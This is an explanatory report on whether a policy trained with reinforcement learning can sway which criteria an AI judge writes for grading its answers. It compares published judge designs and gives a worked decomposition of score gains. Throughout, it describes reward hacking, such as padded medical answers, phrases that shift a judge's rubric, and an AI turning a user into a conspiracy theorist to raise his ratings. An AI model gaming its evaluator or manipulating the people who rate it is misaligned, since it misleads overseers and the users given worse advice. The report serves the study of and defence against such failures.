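# Can a trained model influence which criteria an AI judge applies to its answers?

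## What is a generative judge, and why would it choose its own criteria?

A generative judge is a large language model that grades answers by writing an assessment, from which a program extracts a score or a preference. Researchers also call it an LLM judge or, when its verdicts help train another model, a generative reward model. Developers use these judges for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice, research reports or fiction. Some judges apply criteria that someone else wrote in advance. Others write or select their own, and some of those do so after seeing the answer.

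A model does the grading because training produces more answers than a panel of physicians could grade in time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training against checklists, each run took 300 steps, and at every step the model produced eight answers to each of 64 prompts. That is more than 150,000 answers per run, and each needs a grade before training can move on.

### From one answer to a training update

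In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about the heart. One of their example prompts is "What should I do if someone is experiencing chest pain?" The model being trained is called the policy. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly by chance, so it gives a different answer each time it gets the same question. One answer might tell the reader to call an ambulance immediately, while another might list possible causes and suggest going to the emergency department.

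The judge then checks the answer against a rubric. A criterion is one requirement for an answer to meet, and a rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted by importance. The idea comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They say a good rubric has explicit, organized criteria that a grader can check separately and with repeatable results. Rubrics can fall short of this ideal because, as Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, they are written in ordinary prose, which is ambiguous. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to mention calling emergency services, the judge has to decide whether "get help right away" counts.

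To turn the verdicts into one number, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The table applies the formula to three of the criteria that Ahmadi and colleagues give for the chest-pain question, with three invented answers. (Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack.)

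| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises immediate emergency evaluation for possible acute coronary syndrome | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions calling emergency services | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions red-flag symptoms that increase urgency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score R | | 5/5 = 1.0 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The judge's written assessment of Answer B might note that the answer sends the person to an emergency department and warns about pain spreading to the arm or jaw, but never says to phone for help. Rubrics can also give negative weights to things an answer should not do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves those weights out of the score's denominator and keeps the score between 0 and 1.

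The score R serves as the reward, which training is meant to increase. Reinforcement learning methods improve a system through trial and reward instead of by copying examples. For a language model, they change the policy's parameters so that high-reward answers become more probable. Many setups also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from its starting point, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

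Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) determines how far each answer moves the policy by comparing it with other answers to the same question. The policy samples a group of answers, and the judge scores them all. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The scores in the table average 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so Answer A gets an advantage of +1.22, Answer B gets 0 and Answer C gets −1.22. The update makes answers like A more likely and answers like C less likely. Real groups are larger; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt.

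Only score differences within the group affect training. All three answers mention red-flag symptoms, so that criterion doesn't separate them. If one answer scores higher than the others, training reinforces it, whatever the reason for the higher score.

The method can work well. On 500 heart-related examples from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written criteria, the best model Ahmadi and colleagues trained reached an accuracy of 0.502, up from 0.362 before training.

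### A number or a written assessment

A scalar reward model scores an answer without writing anything first. Engineers typically take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. Such a model runs quickly and takes little compute, but its criteria are implicit in its parameters, where nobody can inspect them. *EvoLM* (2026) raises this objection and proposes written criteria instead. Gunjal and colleagues add that these models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

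A generative judge uses more computation per answer because it writes before it decides, but people can read what it wrote. It may also be more accurate on unfamiliar material. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which a scalar judge and a generative judge, built on the same base model, each picked the best of 32 candidate solutions to mathematics problems unlike those in their training data. The scalar judge's picks were correct about 39% of the time, and the generative judge's were correct 44.6% of the time.

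A judge's written assessment is not necessarily the real reason for its verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, warn that a judge can pick a winner based on length or style and then write criteria to match. They divide judging into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the answers fare on each, and how to combine the results. In the chest-pain example, the rubric fixed the criteria and the formula combined the results, so the judge decided only how the answer fared on each criterion. Judges often decide more. In one variant that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, so it also decides how to combine the results. A judge that writes its own rubric and gives its own verdict makes all three decisions.

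Judges also differ in how many answers they see at once. A pointwise judge scores one answer by itself, while a pairwise judge reads two and chooses the better one. Pointwise judging suits GRPO, which needs a number for every answer. It also takes only one reading per answer, whereas the number of comparisons needed to judge every pair grows with the square of the group's size. But a pointwise judge has to keep its scale consistent across easy and hard questions. A pairwise judge doesn't need to, though its preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) or depend on which answer comes first.

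Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with pairwise judges. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Their training method, online direct preference optimization, learns directly from the preference and needs no score. In this pairwise format, a judge that devises its own criteria may see two answers rather than one when it does so.

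### Why developers let models write the criteria

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often grade a response by comparing its result with a known answer or running its code against tests. Medical advice can't be graded this way. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, rejects matching against a reference answer because several different replies may be clinically appropriate. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, make the same point about long research reports, which often have no single correct version. For such tasks, a person or a model has to write out what a good answer contains.

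Using one general list of criteria for all prompts would take the least work. Gunjal and colleagues tried this, with items such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information, and the resulting policies did worse than those trained on rubrics for individual prompts. The generic items missed what each question required. So every prompt needs its own rubric, and the expert labor of writing them becomes the obstacle.

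Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or roughly 28 hours per prompt, though the total covers building the whole benchmark and not just writing rubrics. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues has 20,166 examples. At 28 hours each, it would take about 280 people a full year. *RULER* (2026), which trains models to produce vector graphics, had a language model write rubrics for 30,737 prompts at a total cost of $2,013, or less than seven cents each. Judging a drawing is different from judging a research report, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is still hard to dismiss.

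The evidence suggests that developers can use cheap, model-written criteria without training much worse models. Gunjal and colleagues tested policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The policy trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with rubrics from a language model that had a reference answer scored about the same, at 35.9%. When the model had no reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. A policy trained on a judge's rating alone, with no rubric, scored 23.9%. Most of the benefit of a rubric therefore remains when a model writes it unaided, but expert knowledge still adds something.

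A model can write criteria without seeing the policy's answer, as in *EvoLM*, where the rubric comes from the question alone. But a developer can also have the judge write criteria while grading, which removes the need for a separate stage and lets the judge fit the criteria to the differences between the answers. The judge that Chen, Zhao and colleagues built works this way. When in use, it receives a question and two answers, writes criteria for that comparison, decides which answer does better on each, and names a winner.

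### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets a higher score from its judge without the improvement that the score should measure. The policy does not need to plan to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including answers that exploit a weakness in the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for instance, a policy trained on medical checklists answered "My baby has a fever" with a reply of more than 10,000 characters that failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case.

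The training score alone cannot reveal reward hacking, because reward hacking also raises that score. Researchers therefore check whether the gains are real with a reference judge, a stronger or independent judge that takes no part in training. Some papers call it the gold judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, a model much larger than the training judges. The usual sign of reward hacking is that the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall.

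A reference judge is also a model, and it makes errors. The one that Raychev and colleagues used agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of the story pairs held back for testing. People wrote those stories, so the figure does not show how well the judge handles stories that a policy writes after long training. When the two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and readers need a reason to trust the reference judge more.

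In the fever case, the policy learned to collect easy points from a checklist it could not change. A judge that writes its checklist after reading the answer removes that restriction, because the answer could influence which criteria the judge picks. Answer B, for example, scored 0.6 because it never mentions calling emergency services. If something in its wording led the judge to leave that criterion out, it would score 3/3 on the remaining two, and the person with chest pain would be no better advised. GRPO would reinforce that gain exactly as it reinforces a gain from better advice. Can training teach a policy to influence the judge's criteria in this way?

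## Where do a judge's criteria come from, and what has it read by then?

An answer can influence a judge's criteria only if the model that writes them has received the answer, so it helps to sort judge designs by what that model's input contains when it writes the criteria. A model writes a response-aware rubric after receiving the answer or answers to be graded, and a response-blind rubric from the task alone.

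A response-aware judge samples its criteria c from p(c | x, y), where x is the question and y is the answer. A response-blind judge samples them from p(c | x), which does not contain y, so rewording the answer cannot make any criterion more or less likely. In the chest-pain example, Answer B never mentions calling emergency services. A response-blind rubric is as likely to require that advice of Answer B as of Answer A, while a response-aware rubric may be more likely to require it of one than of the other.

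The answers can influence a judge's rubric even when the judge writes the rubric first. Many judges print a rubric, then an evaluation, then a verdict. But a language model computes every token from its whole input and whatever it has written so far, so if the input includes the answers, they can affect even the first word of the rubric.

### Judges that read the answers first

DeepSeek-GRM, from April 2025, is response-aware by definition. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built its main version on Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, and it can take one response, a pair or a longer list. The paper's term for criteria is "principles", and its main proposal is to make writing them a part of judging instead of a preparatory step:

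{p_i} ~ p_θ(x, {y_i})

C ~ r_θ(x, {y_i}, {p_i})

Here {y_i} are the responses, {p_i} are the principles, and C is the written critique from which a program extracts the scores. The shared θ means that one model writes both the principles and the critique. Since {y_i} appears in the first line, the model sees the responses when it writes the principles.

The judge chooses only some of its criteria. The prompt lists four general ones (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), followed by the conversation and the responses, and then instructions to add criteria specific to the query and assign weights.

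One of the paper's failure cases shows why it can be hard to tell where a criterion came from. A user asked for a table of promising cryptocurrencies with real-time prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. One response said it had no live data and explained how to research coins. The other gave a new list of prices. The judge's criteria included price accuracy (weighted 30%) and guidance on how to do the analysis (20%). The judge scored the first response 7 and the second 5, although the second was the preferred response in the dataset.

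The user had asked for the analysis itself, not for instructions on doing it, so the 20% criterion fits what one response offered better than it fits the request. Still, the judge might have written the same criterion from the conversation alone. The label is also debatable, since the second response may well have invented its prices. The design allows a response to suggest a criterion to the judge, but this example doesn't prove that one did.

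### Do self-written criteria improve the verdict?

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether principles help existing models on Chat Hard, a part of the RewardBench benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses. They also had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each item, and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on Chat Hard in percent.

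| Judge | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and a little from the filtered ones. The weaker Gemma gained from both. The choice of criteria can change verdicts, but the results for the filtered principles probably overstate how much good criteria help, because the filter used the correct answers to the same items the researchers then tested the judges on. Some principles may have passed the filter because they happened to favor the right response, not because they were good standards for the question.

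The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, aims to make the model write useful principles without such a filter. It has two stages.

The first stage is rejective fine-tuning. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each item three times, each time writing out its principles, a critique and scores. The researchers discarded attempts that reached the wrong result, and dropped items as too easy if all three attempts were right. They then trained the new judge to imitate the remaining attempts, along with general instruction data.

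Some items were so hard that the model rarely got them right. For these, the researchers could include a hint in the prompt naming the best response, which they call hinted sampling. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique when given a hint, especially on reasoning tasks. A hinted model has read the correct verdict as well as the responses before it writes its principles.

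In the second stage, the researchers trained the judge itself with GRPO. It wrote several judgments of the same item, and each earned a reward by a simple rule:

- +1 if the best response received a strictly higher score than every other response, or, for an item with a single response, if the score matched the label
- −1 otherwise

A tie for first place counts as a failure. Self-written criteria helped the judge once it had practiced writing them. After training, it averaged 69.9 over four sets of benchmark results, against 67.5 for a version that wrote no criteria.

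The rule depends only on the scores, so a principle that the judge derives from the question receives the same +1 as one it takes from the stronger response, if both lead to the right winner. The training answers also came from existing datasets, so no policy had adapted them to this judge. Training could therefore produce a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers but whose principles are still open to influence. In online reinforcement learning, a policy would adapt to DeepSeek-GRM, but Liu, Wang and colleagues leave that use to future work.

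### The chain of rubrics in RM-R1

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a family of pairwise judges, also called RM-R1, with a similar rule that gives +1 for naming the preferred response and −1 for anything else. The prompt instructs the judge to classify each task as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its own solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights, evaluates both responses and names a winner. The paper calls this procedure a chain of rubrics.

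The prompt asks for a rubric "tailored to the Client's question and context", which might suggest that the responses play no part in it. The paper's formula for the judgment shows that they can:

r_θ(j | x, y_a, y_b) = Π_t r_θ(j_t | x, y_a, y_b, j_<t)

In this formula, j is the entire written judgment, j_t is its t-th token, and j_<t is everything before that token. The rubric is part of j, so the judge has both responses, y_a and y_b, in context for every word of it. The same is true when the judge writes its own solution to a mathematics problem before the evaluation, so any mistakes in the responses are in context too.

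In the paper's example of how much can depend on the rubric, two judges compared answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A gave a bare list of 11 symptoms, and Chatbot B explained seven. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote a rubric of relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%), and chose A. RM-R1 gave 40% to accuracy, objected to some of the symptoms on A's list, and chose B. Both judges read the same two answers, so the rubrics differed because of the judges' training, and the example is not evidence about whether answers influence the rubric. But it shows how an answer could benefit from a missing criterion, since A won under the rubric that did not mention accuracy.

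Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the better rubric to distillation, in which a model learns from text that stronger models wrote. Before reinforcement learning, RM-R1 imitated almost 9,000 judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them were wrong. For each of those, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty judgment and the correct verdict, and had it write a new judgment to match the verdict.

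In roughly a quarter of the examples, as in DeepSeek-GRM's hinted sampling, the writer was given the winner before it wrote the rubric. The rubric still comes before the verdict in the text and appears to lead to it. A judge that imitates such examples may learn to choose criteria that suit the answer it already favors, though the paper's experiments do not isolate this effect.

The rubric contributed only a small part of RM-R1's accuracy. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored 85.8, and reinforcement learning without rubrics raised the score to 89.5. Telling the judge to write a rubric raised it to 90.1, sorting tasks by type then raised it to 90.8, and distillation raised it to 91.4.

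### Grading the judge's reasons as well as its verdict

A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a judge with poor reasons will often be right by luck. The reward then reinforces the poor reasons along with the verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by also rewarding the content of the judge's critique.

During training, a separate rubric generator receives the question and both responses, and lists the key points that a sound comparison of those two responses should cover. A verifier then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e for the three counts, the quality of the critique is

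q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

This is the F1 score from information retrieval, which combines precision and recall. If a critique gets three key points right, omits one and misstates one, q is 6/9, or about 0.67. The judge's reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the critique. Two judgments with the same correct verdict can therefore get different rewards if one has a better critique.

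If the judge picks the wrong response in every judgment in a group, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal. The method then shows the judge the key points that one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right verdict, and has it try again. If the second attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one.

The rubric generator started with 12,000 comparisons that had human critiques, and its training then extended to 48,000 more that had only a preference label.

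EnGRICH's rubrics are deliberately response-specific, but they grade the judge's critiques, not the answers, and are used only during training. After training, the judge receives only the question and both responses, and it chooses which points to raise as it writes its critique. Better training may improve that choice, but the answers can still affect it.

### A plan that ignores the answers, in theory

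EvalPlanner, from January 2025, comes closer to separating the criteria from the answers. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide a judgment into an evaluation plan z, an execution e that applies the plan to responses a and b, and a verdict y. A plan can contain criteria, tests for a program or a worked reference answer. They model the probability of a verdict as

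p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(y | e, z, x, a, b) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(z | x)

The sums run over all possible plans and executions. In the last factor, p(z | x), the plan depends on the question and not on the responses. The researchers want plans to represent "only the recipe and not the actual evaluation".

In the first round of training, the planning prompt contained the user's question but no responses. For each question, a model wrote five plans, then executed each plan eight times, four times with the responses in one order and four times in the other. The judge first learned to imitate complete judgments that had reached the correct verdict. Direct preference optimization then made judgments with correct verdicts more likely and those with wrong verdicts less likely.

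The finished judge's prompt, by contrast, contains the question and both responses, and even instructs the judge to begin by comparing the responses. The judge then writes the plan, the execution and the verdict as one continuous text, so the plan comes from p(z | x, a, b), regardless of what the formula assumes. Imitating blind plans may have taught the judge to write plans that depend mainly on the question, but nothing forces it to do so once the responses are in the input.

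The separation seems to weaken during training as well. For the second round of preference optimization, Saha and colleagues sampled complete judgments from the partly trained judge and extracted the plans from them. A complete judgment includes a verdict on two responses, so the judge presumably had both responses in its input when it wrote the plan. The second round supplied about 17,000 of the 22,000 response pairs used in training.

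A reader cannot tell from the plan alone whether a criterion came from the user's instructions or from the responses. In the paper's opening example, the user wants only the name and type of a restaurant extracted from a short text. Response A adds the location and price range, and Response B does not. The judge's plan includes a check that the response contains no extra attributes, which Response A fails. The judge could have taken that check from the user's instructions, which clearly rule out extra material, or added it after seeing the mistake, and the plan would look the same either way.

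EvalPlanner was very accurate, scoring 93.9 on RewardBench, but it got that score with plans that could be influenced by the responses. When using the judge, a developer could prevent this influence by calling the model twice, first with only the question to get the plan, and then with the question, the plan and the responses.

### A separate model that receives only the question

Two related systems split the work into two calls, each to a different model. A rubric generator receives the question but not the responses, and writes the criteria. A judge then receives the question, the responses and the finished rubric. *EvoLM*, from the previous section, also generates its criteria without access to the responses.

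In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the language model that creates the training rubrics first reads a question, several responses and labels showing which responses people or scoring models preferred. It then writes criteria that explain those preferences. Some are hard rules, which state explicit requirements in the question, such as a word limit. Others are principles, which describe more general qualities, such as sound reasoning. The same model then applies each rubric to the responses, and the researchers keep only the rubrics with which it reproduces the known preferences.

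The researchers then train the rubric generator to produce those rubrics from the question alone. At grading time, the generator writes a new rubric for the question or retrieves a stored one, and only the judge receives the answers.

Training on labeled responses may give a generator general tendencies, such as requiring detail too often, and a policy could learn to satisfy criteria that recur. But the policy can't change the distribution of criteria for a particular answer by wording it differently, because the generator learned those tendencies before the answer existed and writes the rubric without the answer in its input.

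An 8-billion-parameter version of this system averaged 70.1 over the paper's benchmarks. The same base model scored 57.7 when the researchers only prompted it to write a rubric and then judge, and the better of two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges scored 61.7. At this size, a judge can evidently be competitive without reading the answers before it sets its criteria. The comparison cannot show whether setting criteria this way lowers accuracy, because the systems also differ in their base models and training data.

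Rubric-ARM trains the two models to work together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, write the two steps as

r ~ π_r(· | x; θ_r)

(c, o) ~ π_j(· | x, y⁽¹⁾, y⁽²⁾, r; θ_j)

Here r is the rubric, c is the judge's reasoning and o is its preference. The responses y⁽¹⁾ and y⁽²⁾ appear only in the second line. The two models have separate parameters, θ_r and θ_j.

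Training alternates between the judge and the rubric generator. While the generator is frozen, the judge trains on stored rubrics, with a reward for picking the response labeled as preferred in the dataset and a smaller reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. While the judge is frozen, the generator receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response and 0 otherwise. Each cycle trains the judge first because the generator produces widely varying rubrics early on, which makes its updates noisy. The generator never receives the responses, but their preference labels still affect what it learns, as they do in *OpenRubrics*.

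Xu and colleagues also used the system to train policies. In one setup, the judge compares each sampled answer with a reference answer that the policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token. It compares them in both orders under the same rubric, so swapping the answers cannot change the criteria. The sampled answer earns 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both.

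Response-blind rubrics can differ between answers to the same question. If a system samples a new rubric for each comparison, two answers may face different criteria by chance. A trained model cannot steer that variation through the wording of its answers, and a developer can remove it by storing one rubric per question.

A model that writes the rubric in a separate step may still have read the answers. EnGRICH's rubric generator, for example, is a separate component but reads both responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version of DeepSeek-GRM could write its principles in advance and store them, but it would still write them for a particular query and its responses. Storing them would save time, but the model writing them would still see the answers.

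The table compares what each design allows. A "yes" means that an answer could affect the criteria, not that anyone has observed this.

| Design | What is visible when the criteria are set | Can an answer under grading affect them? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Question, four general criteria and all responses | Yes, through the added criteria and the weights |
| RM-R1 | Question and both responses | Yes |
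| EnGRICH, finished judge | Question and both responses, with no separate rubric step | Yes, through the points it chooses to raise |
| EvalPlanner, first-round training plans | Question alone | No |
| EvalPlanner, finished judge | Question and both responses | Yes, although the formula assumes otherwise |
| OpenRubrics | Question alone | No |
| Rubric-ARM | Question alone | No |

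## How can a policy raise its score by changing the criteria?

When a judge reads an answer before it sets its criteria, the answer can affect its own score in two ways: through how well it does on each criterion, and through which criteria the judge applies. A formula for the judge's expected score keeps the two apart:

R(x, y) = Σ_c p(c | x, y) s(c, x, y)

The sum runs over every criterion c that the judge might apply to answer y. The mark s(c, x, y) measures how well the answer does on that criterion, from 0 to 1. The weight p(c | x, y) is the share of the grade that depends on the criterion, averaged over the rubrics the judge might write, and the weights add up to 1. With a response-blind rubric, the weight is p(c | x), so an answer can change only its marks. The formula assumes, as a slight simplification, that the mark on one criterion doesn't depend on the rest of the rubric.

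### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose a policy used to give answer y to a question and now gives y′. (The question is the same, so x drops out of the notation.) Adding and subtracting Σ p(c | y) s(c, y′), the score y′ would get if the judge kept its weights for y, gives

R(y′) − R(y) = Σ_c p(c | y) [s(c, y′) − s(c, y)] + Σ_c [p(c | y′) − p(c | y)] s(c, y′)

The first sum is the change in quality under the old criteria. The second, the criteria shift, is the part of the difference caused by the judge applying different criteria. This split is the report's own analysis, not a published result about judges.

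In this invented example, a judge grades two answers for accuracy and tone:

| Criterion | Weight for y | Mark of y | Weight for y′ | Mark of y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Score R | | 0.50 | | 0.72 |

The new answer scores 0.22 higher than y, even though it is less accurate and its tone is no better. Under the weights for y, it would score 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, which is below y's score of 0.50. The quality term is therefore 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08, and the criteria shift is 0.72 − 0.42 = +0.30.

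The calculation could also start from the weights for y′. Under those, y would score 0.75, which makes the quality term −0.03 and the shift +0.25. Here y′ is worse under both sets of weights, but the two sets can give different results. If y′ had a perfect mark for tone, it would score 0.06 below y under the weights for y and 0.04 above y under its own. Which answer is better would then depend on which criteria are right, and that can't be determined from the scores.

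Statisticians know this problem from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which uses the same algebra to explain why two groups differ. If one hospital has more deaths than another, its patients may have been sicker or its care worse. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, applied the decomposition to intensive-care patients with raised heart rates, among whom mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, it reduced the gap by 0.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They recommend always reporting both directions, which makes sense for judges too.

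### Why training rewards both parts

GRPO uses only the total score, so it treats both parts the same way. If y and y′ form a group of two, their mean score is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so y′ gets an advantage of +1 and y gets −1. If the weights for y were applied to both answers, these signs would be reversed. The change in criteria therefore makes training reinforce the less accurate answer.

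A policy can change the judge's criteria without intending to or even knowing that a rubric exists. Suppose 1% of its answers open with a warm phrase that draws the judge's attention to tone. With 512 answers per training step, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the phrase would appear about five times per step. If those answers tend to outscore the others in their groups, the phrase becomes more common, and later steps reinforce it more often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this process amplification, in which an evaluator's error that is rare in the original model's answers can become common after optimization.

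The phrase has to shift the judge's rubric weights in the same direction fairly consistently. If the rubrics only vary at random, the effect averages out over many answers. The policy doesn't need to be stronger than the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a policy built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that misled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

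*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking in general to the evaluator compressing many features of an answer into one score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may then get the same reward, and training pushes the policy toward whatever earns reward more easily than doing the real task. With a response-aware judge, an answer may also lead the judge to give more weight to criteria that are easy to satisfy. The standard the judge applies can therefore change from answer to answer even if its parameters stay fixed throughout training.

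The closest formal model comes from research on people whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions can alter the reward function that evaluates them. In its example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but he rates it at +100 once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximizes the ratings Bob gives at each step and has more than two steps, it will always show him the theories, because the later positive ratings outweigh the initial negative one.

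With a response-aware judge, the policy doesn't even lose score initially. The judge reads the whole answer before grading it, so any influence the answer has on the criteria already affects that answer's score.

### When several answers share one rubric

Pairwise judges write one rubric for two answers, and DeepSeek-GRM can write one for a longer list. The weights then depend on all the answers together, and the difference between any two of them is

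R(y_i) − R(y_j) = Σ_c p(c | y_1, …, y_n) [s(c, y_i) − s(c, y_j)]

The judge applies the same weights to both answers, so criteria shift explains none of the difference between their scores. But each answer can still influence the shared weights, and how much it gains from a criterion depends on how badly its rivals do on that criterion.

This changes the incentive in the worked example. Both answers have a mark of 0.9 for tone, so a higher weight on tone no longer gives y′ an advantage. y′ trails by 0.08 when accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and by 0.03 when the weight is 0.3. Even with no weight on accuracy, y′ would only tie.

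To win, y′ needs a criterion on which y is weak. Suppose y′ contains many examples and y contains few, so the judge adds a criterion for examples. If y′ scores 0.8 on that criterion and y scores 0.2, with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for tone and 0.2 for examples, y′ wins by 0.58 to 0.51. The result is the same whether or not the question called for examples.

Developers have good reason to want criteria that separate the answers. *RuACT* (2026) found that, in a medical training run with fixed rubrics, about 61% of the criteria had no effect on the comparison within their group, because either every answer met the criterion (36%) or none did (25%). To avoid such criteria, *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) prompts its judge to exclude any that apply equally to all the responses.

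Reading the answers can help a judge find the differences that matter. In a physics example from *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an untrained rubric generator produced criteria such as correct formatting and step-by-step presentation. Both answers met these criteria and tied. After training, the generator's criteria favored a coherent estimate over an answer that relied on an implausibly high rotation speed.

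Still, a criterion can separate answers without being a fair requirement. *EvoRubric* (2026), which rewards its generator for criteria that separate the current answers, warns that such a criterion "may encode an unsupported requirement". A policy could benefit from any unusual feature that the judge notices and treats as a merit. Once every answer has that feature, it no longer separates them, and some other feature gives the advantage.

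An answer can influence the shared criteria even when the model that writes them hasn't read it. When every answer meets a criterion, *RuACT* shifts part of its weight to narrower criteria. A model proposes these from the question and the original criterion, without seeing the answers, but the system keeps only those that some of the current answers pass and others fail. The narrower criteria share the original criterion's weight, which limits the effect.

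### When is a change of criteria justified?

Some criteria become relevant only because of what an answer contains. If a user asks how to remove duplicates from a list, the judge should check whether the code runs when an answer includes a program, but not when it only explains the method in words. *CriticGen* (2026) writes a separate rubric for each answer, aimed at the ways that answer might fail. The rubric includes checks of whether the reasoning steps are consistent and whether the conclusion follows from them, which depend on the steps the answer took.

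When a model praises the friendly tone of its own answer, the tone may deserve credit, but accuracy remains just as important to the person who asked.

One way to tell legitimate from illegitimate shifts is to ask whether someone who knew only the task would accept the change as a general rule. They would accept "If an answer contains code, check that the code runs" for any programming question, but not "If an answer is friendly, check its facts less carefully." The rule about code could go into a response-blind rubric as a conditional criterion. But nobody can foresee every claim or method that an answer might contain, so some legitimate criteria will come up only after the judge has read the answer.

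A relevant criterion can still receive too much weight. Suppose answer y from the worked example adds a trivial program that runs correctly. The judge gives the program a weight of 0.30 and reduces the other weights in proportion, to 0.56 for accuracy and 0.14 for tone. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.65, although the rest of the answer is just as inaccurate. It was legitimate for the judge to check the code, but it gave the check so much weight that an easy success made up for factual errors.

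The entire gain of 0.15 would still count as criteria shift if the program were exactly what the user needed, because the old criteria gave code no weight. A large shift is therefore a reason to examine the criteria, but doesn't prove reward hacking by itself. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob: a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

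### Criteria shift and two similar problems

A policy can also gain undeserved points without changing the criteria. Its answer may meet a criterion's wording but not its purpose, or it may fool the judge into crediting a criterion it doesn't meet. The table shows how each problem might look in the chest-pain example from the first section.

| Problem | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria shift (illegitimate) | A long, comforting answer leads the judge to grade reassurance and leave out calling emergency services | Grade the answer under a rubric written for another answer |
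| Superficial compliance | The answer mentions emergency services in its last line, after a page of home remedies | Compare the score with an overall rating made without the rubric |
| Fooling the grader | The answer says only to go to a hospital, and the judge credits it with mentioning emergency services | Have a stronger judge apply the same rubric |

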